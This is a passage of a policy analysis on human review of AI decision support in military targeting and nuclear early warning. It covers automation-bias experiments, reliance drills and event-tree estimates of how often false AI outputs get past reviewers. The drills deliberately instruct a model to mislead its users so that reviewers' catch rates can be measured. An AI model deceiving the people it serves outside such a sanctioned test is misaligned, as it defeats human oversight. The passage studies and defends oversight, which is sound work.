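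Problems with definitions have hindered UN efforts to regulate autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe one influential proposal under which a weapon counts as autonomous only if it can expand its own capabilities beyond human expectations, without human intervention. Almost no weapon in service does this, so a government could support a ban without giving up any of its own weapons.

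Of the three positions, the ICRC's applies most directly to a headquarters. In its view, people must decide whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and they cannot pass that responsibility to software. They may use AI to inform the decision, but relying on a single system's output to decide that something is a military objective "is unlikely to satisfy this obligation". The ICRC therefore wants systems that let users check an output against another source, and commanders who preserve time for deliberation. It points out that US Army guidance on preventing civilian casualties recognises "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a useful technique. None of this binds a state that reads the law differently, but it is specific enough for a staff to apply immediately, which the other two positions are not.

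### The argument from the law of war

The legal case for fixed human checks runs as follows:

1. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one.
2. If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as a civilian.
3. These duties apply to each attack separately, so a good record in other attacks does not discharge them.
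4. Somebody must therefore examine the evidence for each target, however reliable the software is on average.

The first two premises come from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified. The treaty includes a similar presumption for buildings that normally serve civilians, such as schools. The United States can dispute the exact wording but has less room to dispute the basic duty. The ICRC treats precautions in attack as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty, and holds that commanders must assess the information available from all sources.

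An example supports the third premise. Suppose 99 of every 100 buildings a system nominates are military, but drone footage of the next one shows children in the yard. An officer who ordered the strike because the software is usually right would be relying on an average across nominations and ignoring evidence about this building, which the law required them to weigh. A force could keep its average error rate below a very strict limit and still break the law in that one attack. A risk threshold therefore cannot replace verification of individual targets, and this part of the argument seems sound.

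The step from a duty to verify to a duty of human review is weaker. The treaty requires verification but does not specify a method, and a second sensor or an automatic comparison with a current map might sometimes verify a target better than an officer looking at a screen. The argument therefore also depends on the ICRC's claim that only people can make the legal judgment. Even then, the law demands a real examination of the evidence, which a rule that "an officer must approve" may not produce.

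Error rates also affect how much "doubt" an officer should have about a nomination. An officer who knows that one nomination in 1,000 is wrong can reasonably trust a nomination more than an officer who knows that the figure is one in ten. An officer who has no figure cannot tell how much doubt the output deserves. The treaty does not say how much doubt triggers the presumption. The legal duty is fixed, but carrying it out sensibly requires some of the same data that a quantitative approach would collect.

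The argument also does not cover every harmful error. In Minab, the presumption in favour of schools could have helped only if somebody had doubted that the building was a naval facility, and the official database gave them no reason to doubt it. The legal question is whether it was feasible to find the analyst's note, which was in a separate tool. The planned boarding of the Chinese ship was probably not an attack in the legal sense, at least until someone opened fire, so the duty to verify targets would not have applied to it directly.

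### The practical arguments

A fixed rule can also be easier to follow under pressure. An officer on a night shift, with aircraft waiting, can apply "no strike on a single source" but not "keep false strikes below one in 10,000 a year", which is an instruction for whoever designs the targeting process. Only specific rules have this advantage, since "Exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" gives the officer hardly more help than the numerical target does.

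Fixed rules can also apply before software has a track record. A command can require two sources on the day new software arrives, whereas a useful error rate takes time to measure and may describe a version that the supplier has since replaced. This matters more under a policy of fielding new models without delay, and most for events such as a false nuclear warning, where the aim is to prevent the failures needed to calculate a rate. But a rule adopted without data can also stay in force for years without anybody learning whether it works.

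ARI also argues that if the law makes human involvement the default, a commander who wants to dispense with it must explain why. Without such a rule, the person who wants to slow things down has to make the case, usually against colleagues who can point to how many more targets the software finds. Horowitz told NOTUS that he is not especially worried about a revised directive because the military wants weapons that work, but he still thinks Congress could usefully write the human role in decisions on the use of force into law.

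### Vague words and nominal approval

The most common complaint about Directive 3000.09 is that its key phrase has no clear definition. Horowitz said in 2023 that the revision was meant to produce a common understanding of the directive, but Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The problem is worse for decision support. If an officer spends four seconds on each of 200 nominations and approves all of them, the phrase doesn't establish whether the officer exercised an appropriate level of judgment. The Senate's additions help with weapons, since an inspector can test whether a shutdown switch works, but a switch doesn't help someone decide whether to believe a paragraph produced by a decision support system.

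Approval can also become a formality. ARI cites two accidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. In the first, which destroyed a British Tornado jet, the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. The Army responded with a fixed rule that crews keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Later, a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The director either did not know or had forgotten that, in the system's current mode, this order would automatically lead to an engagement, and the system shot down a second aircraft.

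The second accident is more troubling for supporters of human approval, because the rule was in force and a person took the required step without realising it was a decision to fire. Similarly, commanders who acted on the report about the Chinese ship did not know they were deciding whether to trust a chatbot.

Two accidents cannot show how often such failures happen. ARI writes that human supervision has "repeatedly failed", but a fair assessment would also count the times a Patriot crew correctly held fire, which leave fewer records. Experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers catch an AI system's errors.

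Rosen and Anderson-Samways try to make human approval more than a formality. They want careful review of each target, a named individual accountable for each engagement, legal review of the software itself, training in how it fails, and logs that include the model's written reasoning. The logs would help investigators, though the model's explanations can be false, as its answers can. The shortage of targeting staff that Shanahan described would make careful review of each target harder, and the memo does not say whether a force should find more analysts or accept fewer targets.

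### Rules that age

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on military AI will look outdated within six months. Simmons-Edler and colleagues support the general point, arguing that existing rules suit older weapons that follow fixed instructions and behave predictably, but fit poorly with models that are hard to interpret and can get worse after deployment. A reviewer who has learned one version's typical mistakes may look for the wrong ones in the next version.

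This objection conflicts with the complaint about vagueness. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has survived since 2012 largely because it mentions no technology or number. Horowitz told NOTUS that the current directive was drafted to adapt to new technologies. A precise rule, such as a minimum number of seconds or a required type of test, gives officers more guidance but will become obsolete sooner. Legislators can reduce this problem by putting a lasting duty in the statute and the details in a directive that the Pentagon updates. The annual review in NSPM-11 could be used to keep the details current, but an administration that wants faster deployment could also use it to loosen them every year.

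### Would five seconds help?

The most precise proposal, from ARI, is for Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission made it necessary, provided that Congress was notified. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt.

The five-second figure rests partly on a 2017 laboratory study of how long drivers of automated cars need to grasp the traffic around them, and partly on Canadian military research into aids for telling friend from foe. ARI concludes that people need at least about three seconds to build a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Five seconds is meant to be near the bottom of the range in which judgment is possible. But the time a driver needs to notice a nearby car is a poor guide to the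 time a targeting officer needs to judge whether a building is a barracks. The driver looks directly at the cars and has seen thousands of similar roads, while the officer looks at a label on a map, and the evidence for that label may be in a file that is not open.

The Patriot cases also fit the proposal badly. ARI writes that when an engagement takes ten seconds or less, there is no meaningful difference between automatic and manual control because the operator cannot process the recommendation and override it. If that is right, five seconds is too short. The exemption for urgent defence would also probably cover air-defence systems like Patriot, so the rule might not have applied to the accidents that motivate it. The group concedes that time alone does not guarantee meaningful oversight and that operators also need training, a clear display and a command culture that encourages them to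 question the machine.

The proposal would still be useful for weapons. It would stop a system from moving from detection to attack before anyone could react, and it would make weapons that wait for a person the legal default. The second effect would hold even if five is the wrong number.

The requirement would do almost nothing for a staff reading a report, because it covers autonomous engagements and none takes place. If a command instead imposed a five-second wait on every AI output, a person reading at 240 words a minute would get through 20 words. One officer could comply for 1,000 nominated targets in 83 minutes without opening a file. Lack of time was not the main problem in either of the 2026 cases. In one, commanders had time to assemble a boarding party but did not find out where the claim about the cargo came from. In the other, staff reviewed the building in Minab several times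 over several years.

A longer minimum review time would matter mainly because it would limit the number of targets. Twenty people, each reviewing targets individually for eight hours, could approve at most 960 a day at ten minutes each, but only 160 at an hour each. The longer minimum would slow the pace that worried Shanahan, so commanders who bought the software for its speed would resist it.

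Even a mandatory hour of review doesn't ensure that the reviewer examines the file, since they can leave it open and do something else. A rule that requires a specific action would be harder to satisfy by waiting, and an inspector could check compliance afterwards. If reviewers had to record the date of the newest image of each building before approving it as a target, the person who reviewed the school in Minab would have had to record a date seven years in the past.

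## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Whether approval is enough depends largely on the share of false outputs that reviewers catch, a figure that appears in neither Directive 3000.09 nor the Senate's text.

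### The reviewer's detection rate

Let h be the share of an AI system's outputs that are false, and d the share of those that the reviewer catches. The share of all outputs that are false and get past the reviewer is then h(1 − d). If a system nominates 1,000 targets and 20 are false, h is 2 percent. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the false targets lets four through, and one who catches 50 percent lets ten through. Raising d from 80 to 90 percent cuts the four to two, the same reduction as halving the system's error rate.

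Better software can lower d, however, because people who seldom find a mistake tend to stop looking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. If an upgrade reduces the 20 false targets to five but d falls from 80 to 30 percent, the number that get through falls only from 4 to 3.5.

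In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) relays a stronger argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable. The formula limits this danger, because five false targets cannot produce more than five misses even if the reviewer approves everything. The upgrade could therefore at worst raise the number of misses from four to five. With fewer than four false targets, the command would be safer than before even with no review, provided that the software did not also multiply the number of nominations.

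A command can measure the detection rate, d, only for outputs that can be judged right or wrong, such as a label on a vehicle. Pfaff points out that nobody can verify a prediction of enemy intent in advance, and that a plan that fails may still have been the best one available. For predictions and plans, a command can measure d only for the factual claims they contain, such as travel times.

### The West Point experiment

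Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each of ten pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, judging by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. In most rounds they received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right, and also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.

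The paper measures automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3 percent of the time and members of the public 18.2 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap. The paper also gives figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, which are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

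Cadets catch fewer than 92 percent of errors, because an error also gets through when wrong advice agrees with a cadet who has already misidentified the aircraft and so has no reason to switch. Cadets got 77 percent of the untimed practice rounds right. If they did as well in the easier timed rounds, then out of 100 pieces of wrong advice, about 23 would have confirmed a mistake the cadet had already made and another eight would have changed a correct answer. That puts d at about 69 percent. The public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing between two options, and the same calculation gives them a d of about 34 percent. These are rough estimates, but in both groups most of the misses come from people who could not do the task well enough, and fewer from people who changed a correct answer because of the AI's advice.

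Cadets changed their answers about as often when the advice came from a human analyst as when it came from an AI, so some of what looks like automation bias may be an ordinary willingness to take advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' advantage, though they say they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives little support to exposure to AI as an explanation, because participants' background in AI had no significant effect on whether they followed wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways, as the cadets were volunteers from one American academy who took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022.

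The public sample came from an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know enough to trust AI but not enough to recognise its limits. If they are right, a short course could make a staff less careful than no course, which is a risk for the AI curriculum that NSPM-11 ordered. But the researchers did not assign anyone to learn about AI, and their figures include switches to both correct and wrong advice.

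### Advice from a chatbot

People did much worse at catching errors in an experiment with a language model. Shaw and Nave, researchers at the Wharton business school, gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Of the participants, 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Without telling them, the researchers had set it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short explanation.

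Participants consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles. They followed its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time, which makes d about 20 percent. They followed its correct answers 92.7 percent of the time, so they distinguished only slightly between good and bad advice. Access to the chatbot also raised their confidence by 11.7 percentage points, although about half of its answers were wrong.

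Deference explains only part of this. People working without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles, so many of those who accepted a wrong answer could not have found the right one themselves. The change from that baseline is a fairer measure of the damage. Accuracy fell to 31.5 percent on puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer ready and rose to 71.0 percent when it had the right one.

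Two differences between the studies may explain why the West Point cadets did better. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the puzzle-solvers could go straight to the chatbot. The cadets could also check the advice against a picture, while the puzzle-solvers had to solve the puzzle themselves to check the chatbot. Staff work with language models is more like the puzzles in both respects, because an officer who asks for a summary of forty reports usually has not read them. The wording of the answer probably matters too. *Plausibility as Failure*, a study of how people deal with language-model errors, attributes unnoticed mistakes to plausible wording, mental shortcuts and the effort of checking.

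In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who received incentives for accuracy and immediate feedback on each answer were far more likely to override wrong advice, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). A command can emphasize accuracy, and it can give immediate feedback in exercises, where the trainers know the answers. It can rarely give such feedback on real intelligence, because the truth may emerge months later or not at all.

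### Rejecting correct advice

A reviewer who rejects every output has a d of 100 percent but makes the system useless. Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when there is good reason to accept it. Measuring it requires a second number, the share of true outputs that the reviewer rejects. Suppose a reviewer rejects 18 of 20 false targets (90 percent) and 98 of 980 true ones (10 percent). About five out of six rejections are then mistakes, and colleagues may start to press for fewer rejections.

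Rejecting an output is not always the cautious choice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favor of their own wrong judgment.

The largest experiment on military personnel found aversion to AI and no automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI system, especially if they expected high collateral damage, according to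 Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Giving them more detailed information eliminated the difference.

This is good evidence that soldiers do not always trust machines more than people, despite the impression given by press reports of nominal reviews in Gaza. It does not show how many errors soldiers catch, because the comparison is between human and AI recommendations, not between true and false ones. Officers may scrutinize an AI's recommendation more than a colleague's and still not scrutinize it enough. A rise in approvals after reviewers saw more detail does not prove that they judged better either, because detail can also make a false recommendation more convincing.

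*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment in which 81 officer cadets played a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips carried correct AI-style labels, some carried wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets decided correctly.

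The labels, whether wrong or correct, therefore had no detectable effect on how often the cadets made the right decision, even though the cadets could have used help. In one set of clips, they were right much less often when the person carried a camera than when the person carried a rifle. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, which may have led some cadets to ignore every label. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. The most likely explanation is that people rely on their own eyes when they can see the scene, which someone reading a summary of intercepts cannot do.

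Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion" rates of 44 to 45 percent in both groups, but these figures are hard to use because they apparently include every participant who did not switch after correct advice, even those who already agreed with it. If the cadets' figure included only rejections, and about half of the AI's advice was correct, cadets would have rejected correct advice nearly nine times out of ten. That is implausible for people who scored 77 percent without help.

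### What raises or lowers the rate

Access to evidence probably matters most, although no experiment here varied it alone. It also limits how many errors even a diligent reviewer can catch. A reviewer with no other source will almost never catch a stale record such as the Minab entry, so d is close to zero in such cases.

Time and difficulty also matter. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed less time and completely hid one of the aircraft's features, so the experiment does not show how much of the increase came from hurry and how much from missing evidence. A heavier workload worsens both problems, because an officer with twice as many outputs to review in a shift has half as long to look for the evidence behind each one.

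Telling reviewers that a system has been tested can also make them check its advice less carefully. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, which is reasonable if tested systems are more accurate. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The certificates that ARI wants for military AI could similarly lead reviewers to check less carefully, even for errors that the tests did not cover.

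The effect of rank is unknown. Kahn and colleagues name non-commissioned officers and mid- to late-career officers as groups for future experiments. Experience should help reviewers recognise implausible claims, but a reviewer's seniority could make it harder for subordinates to object. A measurement of d should count only the errors people report, because a junior officer's unspoken doubt does not help correct an error.

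### What survey tasks leave out

None of the experiments measured d in a working headquarters, and several features of their design probably make reviewers look better than they would be on duty:

- The aircraft survey took cadets a median of 12 minutes, too short for the fatigue of a night shift to set in.
- The advice was often wrong. Someone who meets an error every few rounds has more reason to stay alert than someone who meets one a week.
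- Participants in the aircraft task formed their own view before they received advice. An officer who reads the AI's answer first may never form one.
- Participants knew which advice came from an AI, unlike the commanders who acted on the report about the Chinese ship.

Real stakes could have the opposite effect. The Israeli personnel were most wary of AI when they expected high collateral damage, and they might be warier still in a real strike. The size of the difference between the survey results and performance in war is therefore unknown, and even its direction is uncertain.

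The aircraft task also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. h(1 − d) excludes these errors because a reviewer cannot reject an output that does not exist. If a system never flags that a building is a school, even a perfect review of what it does flag will not catch the omission.

### Reliance drills

A command can measure how often its reviewers catch AI errors by planting some. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues call this a reliance drill in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024). The organisers secretly alter an AI system's output, either by hand or by instructing the model to mislead its user. People pass if they report the error and fail if they accept it. Companies already run similar tests by sending employees fake scam emails to see who falls for them.

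Hunter and colleagues divide the work into five steps:

1. Choose the errors. They must be serious enough to matter but not so obvious that anyone would notice.
2. Assess the risk. A surprise drill during normal work is the most realistic, but a planted error could cause real harm if nobody stops it in time.
3. Run the drill.
4. Check for damage, including low morale and excessive distrust of AI.
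5. Correct over-reliance, starting with a warning and moving on to training or a change in procedure if many people fail.

In Hunter and colleagues' military example, an operator uses AI to detect threats in satellite data, intelligence reports and ground surveillance. The planted errors range from slight exaggerations of a harmless signal to mistakes that could kill people, and the operator is supposed to find them by comparing the AI's conclusions with the other data. Because of the danger, Hunter and colleagues would hold these drills, and any for nuclear command and control, only in a dedicated training environment. They suggest long sessions to reproduce the sustained vigilance the job requires.

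A drill based on the Chinese ship could give analysts a cargo manifest, some intercepts and an AI summary that mentions a nuclear component found in neither. Trainers would count how many analysts flag the invented component before sending the summary on. They could then rewrite the same claim as a standard intelligence report and count how many members of a planning staff flag it. This would produce a separate d for each stage and show whether the formal report makes the error harder to catch. Trainers should also include unaltered summaries, because otherwise a staff could get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

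The share of errors that reviewers catch can depend on which errors are planted. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used the same method on automated reviewers of scientific papers, planting about 180 errors in each of two fields. On the astrophysics papers, the weakest reviewers found less than 3 percent of the planted errors and the best found about 71 percent. Almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, so a command that planted only blatant errors would overestimate how well its reviewers perform. The results also give commands a reason to test a second AI system before replacing human reviewers with it.

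A useful drill also needs many planted errors. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, the measured d is 80 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be from 67 to 89 percent. If they catch 320 out of 400, the range narrows to 76 to 84 percent. Both ranges assume that each catch is independent, but one careless reviewer may account for many of the misses. Planting enough errors is harder when the drill has to be realistic. Hunter and colleagues suggest altering one in a thousand AI-drafted emails for a drill with doctors. At that rate, planting 50 errors would take 50,000 emails. Trainers can plant errors more densely, but participants will then expect them, and the measured d will be higher than the true figure.

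Drills might also improve d, because they give officers the kind of quick feedback that helped Shaw and Nave's participants. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial with about 150 medical students to test this, but they report no results. For now, the main reason to run drills is to measure d. If officers review every nomination in a drill but miss half of the planted errors, the command has complied with a rule that a human must review each output, and it has also learned how little protection the rule provides.

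### What a rule would have to specify

"An officer must approve every AI-nominated target" does not affect any of the conditions that determine d. A rule that did might read as follows:

The reviewer records a judgment based on the original imagery or reporting before seeing the AI's assessment. The command limits each reviewer's nominations per shift to a number at which drills have shown that reviewers catch at least 90 percent of planted errors and wrongly reject no more than 5 percent of true outputs. It reports drill results separately for invented facts, wrong labels and outdated records. If any result falls short, the command reduces the workload or stops using the system for that task until it has corrected the problem.

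The numbers are placeholders, but each sentence addresses a weakness in the evidence. Recording a judgment first recreates the condition under which the cadets worked and forces the reviewer to open the source, though it also takes up some of the time the software was supposed to save. A workload limit does more than a minimum review time because the command sets it according to how many errors reviewers catch. Reporting results separately for each type of error keeps a high score on invented facts from hiding a d of zero on outdated database entries. For those entries, the command would probably have to give reviewers a second source before they could pass.

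Someone would also have to record the drill scores. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that military units appoint responsible AI officers to document system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report accidents. Drill scores could go in the same records. A rule could also require two reviewers, but the second would help less if both tend to miss the same errors.

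The provision on updates would be the hardest to write. A new version of a model may make fewer but different mistakes, and reviewers who have learned to spot invented sources may miss a plausible error in a calculation. The old value of d would then no longer apply. A mandatory new drill before every major update would keep the measurement current but slow the rapid deployment that NSPM-11 requires.

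## Building a quantitative risk assessment with an event tree

A reliance drill measures how often one group of reviewers catches one kind of error. To estimate how often a false output will end in a wrongful action, a command has to combine that figure with the number of false outputs and the performance of every other safeguard. Engineers have calculated risk this way for nuclear power plants since the 1970s. Saltini and Pan want governments to do the same for AI in nuclear command and control, and to keep the estimated risk below a fixed limit.

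### Why human control does not limit the risk

Saltini and Pan object that a promise of human control, such as the 2024 statement by the United States and China, specifies who decides but not how often that person receives false information, how long they have to check it, or whether they trust the machine too much or too little. Two states could both keep the promise even if one's risk of an accidental launch were a thousand times the other's.

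They also have practical reasons for preferring a number. Nuclear-armed states will use AI in different places, so a rule about one technology would suit some of them and miss others, while a limit on the outcome would apply to all. Like other critics of fixed rules, they expect rules about particular guardrails to fall behind new models. Finally, no state can easily check whether another keeps a human in the loop. This reason also counts against their proposal, because outsiders would find it at least as hard to check a probability calculated for a secret warning system.

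Under the proposal, states would first agree that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear weapon use. They would then turn this goal into a measurable objective, for example a risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Each state would calculate whether its combination of AI and other systems met the objective. If it did not, the state would take AI out of the riskiest tasks or strengthen the safeguards. The United States and China would begin, and other states would join later.

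Saltini and Pan accept that the calculation may prove impossible, but they think it would still be worth attempting because failure would reveal that a commitment to human control is inadequate. That conclusion is slightly too strong. A failed calculation would show that nobody knows how large the risk is with humans in control. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the risk is high.

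Their method also keeps people in the decision. The calculation includes a human reviewer as one of several safeguards, with their own failure rate.

### The civil nuclear precedent

American regulators originally judged reactors safe without calculating how likely an accident was. They considered a set of severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and relied on defence in depth (several layers of safeguards). According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, there was no method for measuring the safety of light-water reactors, the standard American type, until the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975. That study traced the sequences of failures that could lead from one fault to a release of radiation, and estimated the probability of each sequence.

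Regulators made little use of such methods until 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Both major investigations of the accident recommended using them more widely. In 1983 the NRC adopted trial objectives but told its staff not to use them in licensing. One objective was that a large-scale core melt should normally happen less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation.

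The NRC issued its final policy in 1986. Its first goal was that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of any member of the public. To measure this, the NRC set the acceptable risk of death from a plant at 0.1 percent of the risk from other causes, with separate calculations for prompt deaths in accidents and deaths from cancer. The policy also contains the benchmark that Saltini and Pan cite, an average of less than one large release of radioactive material per 1,000,000 years of reactor operation.

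The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) committed the agency to using probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's name for quantitative risk assessment, more widely in all its regulatory work. The agency wanted the method to complement its existing rules and support defence in depth.

This history supports Saltini and Pan's method better than it supports their limit. The NRC proposed the 1986 benchmark "for further staff examination", and added that its safety goals did not replace its regulations and were not the sole basis for a licence. In 1995 it repeated that the goals were for judging regulations in general, not individual plants. Saltini and Pan want to use a number to decide whether a particular configuration of systems is acceptable, but the NRC declined to use its goals that way. When it did apply risk assessment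 to individual plants, it did so largely to find weak points that needed attention.

### An event tree for a hallucinated threat

An event tree starts from one fault, the initiating event, and follows it through each safeguard in turn. The path ends safely if a safeguard works, and otherwise continues to the next one. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each failure along a path gives the frequency of the outcome at its end.

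A nuclear reactor is a simple example with one safeguard. In 1987 the NRC's advisory committee recommended that core melts happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and that fewer than one in ten lead to a large release. A plant that barely met both objectives would have a large release every 100,000 years on average, ten times as often as the 1986 benchmark allows. To meet the benchmark with the same rate of core melts, it would have to contain 99 out of 100 of them.

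Saltini and Pan describe an event tree for hallucinated threat data but do not put numbers in it. The figures in this example are illustrative. An AI decision support system at an early-warning centre writes 10,000 assessments a year, about 27 a day, and one in 1,000 reports a threat that does not exist. An automatic cross-check compares each reported threat with other sensors and misses one false threat in 100. Two people then review the source data, one after the other, and each misses one in ten.

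| Stage | Share of false threats missed | False threats remaining per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI assessment | – | 10 |
| Automatic cross-check | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| First reviewer | 1 in 10 | 0.01 |
| Second reviewer | 1 in 10 | 0.001 |

The centre would act wrongly 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years on average. Many commanders would probably be content with that rate, but if every wrongful action were a launch, it would be 10,000 times the limit Saltini and Pan suggest. With the same safeguards, the centre could meet the limit only if the AI system hallucinated a threat in at most one assessment in 10,000,000.

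The tree also shows how the result changes if an assumption is too generous. Most people in the experiments missed more than one error in ten. If each reviewer missed 31 percent, the rough estimate for the West Point cadets, the result would be almost 0.01 wrongful actions a year. If each missed 80 percent, like the people who took a chatbot's advice on puzzles, it would be 0.064 a year, or about one every 16 years. Neither task closely resembles missile warning, so these figures show only how sensitive the result is to the reviewers' miss rate.

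### When the second reviewer repeats the first one's mistake

The calculation so far assumes that the second reviewer catches nine in ten of the false threats that the first reviewer missed, which is unlikely. A false threat that fooled one trained person is probably more convincing than average. Both reviewers may be looking at the same display, with the same information missing. The second may also know that a colleague has already accepted the report. Each of these makes the safeguards dependent, meaning that if one check fails, the next is more likely to fail too.

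The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), written at Sandia Laboratories for the NRC, gives the classic way to allow for this. Let p be the probability that the second reviewer fails when working independently. Under what the handbook calls high dependence, the probability that the second reviewer fails once the first has failed is (1 + p)/2, as if the second copied the first one's mistake half the time and worked independently the other half. With p at 10 percent, the second reviewer misses 55 percent of the false threats that get past the first.

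The handbook has five levels of dependence, whose formulas Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out. Applied to the two reviewers, they give these results:

| Dependence | Formula | Second reviewer misses | Wrongful actions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 10% | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 14.5% | 0.0015 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 23% | 0.0023 |
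| High | (1 + p)/2 | 55% | 0.0055 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 0.01 |

High dependence between the reviewers raises the expected frequency from 0.001 to 0.0055 wrongful actions a year, or one about every 180 years. Under complete dependence, the second reviewer does not reduce the risk at all.

A fixed rule that requires two reviewers treats all five rows as equally safe. The same problem arises in reactor regulation, where the older rules required a plant to withstand any single failure. According to the 1995 NRC statement, one advantage of probabilistic methods is that they also include common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several safeguards together.

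The formulas have weak foundations. Yang and Park point out that Swain and Guttmann documented no basis for the shares of 5, 14 and 50 percent used for the three middle levels, and that they recommended others revise these values once data became available. More than 40 years later, analysts still use the original values.

Yang and Park began replacing them with data from students who operated a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of consecutive actions, they estimated the degree of dependence at between about 20 and 100 percent. Each estimate is based on only 12 to 16 students, of whom one or two failed both actions. The analysis also assumes that a student unaffected by the earlier failure would get the second action wrong only once in 1,000 attempts. For the lowest estimate, five students failed the first action and one of them also failed the second. If the second action was so hard that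 one student in five would have failed it anyway, the true dependence was zero. And since the same student performed both actions, the results provide little evidence about dependence between two different people.

The 50 percent in the high-dependence formula is therefore best treated as a warning that the effect may be large. A command could measure its own figure in a reliance drill by giving a second reviewer the errors that the first one missed and counting how many the second also misses. A newer NRC model from 2021 could help explain the result, because it traces how the first failure changes the circumstances in which the next person acts.

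Human errors can also depend on errors in the automatic cross-check. The false threats that survive the cross-check are those that agree with the other sensors, so a reviewer who consults the same sensors will find them convincing. Swain and Guttmann devised their formula for human actions, but if the same degree of dependence applied here, the first reviewer would also miss 55 percent of these false threats. The centre would then act wrongly 0.03 times a year, or once in 33 years, although no safeguard performs worse on its own than it did in the original example.

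### Which change lowers the risk most

Improvements that look similar have very different effects when some safeguards depend on others. If all the safeguards were independent, halving any single failure rate would halve the result, and the commander could pick the cheapest improvement. The table starts from the case in which the second reviewer is highly dependent on the first, which gives a result of 0.0055.

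| Change | Wrongful actions per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0055 |
| Train the second reviewer to miss 5% instead of 10% when working independently | 0.0053 |
| Add a third reviewer, highly dependent on the second | 0.0030 |
| Halve the AI system's hallucination rate | 0.0028 |
| Train both reviewers to miss 5% | 0.0026 |
| Make the second reviewer independent of the first | 0.0010 |
| Add an independent automatic check that misses 1 in 100 | 0.00006 |

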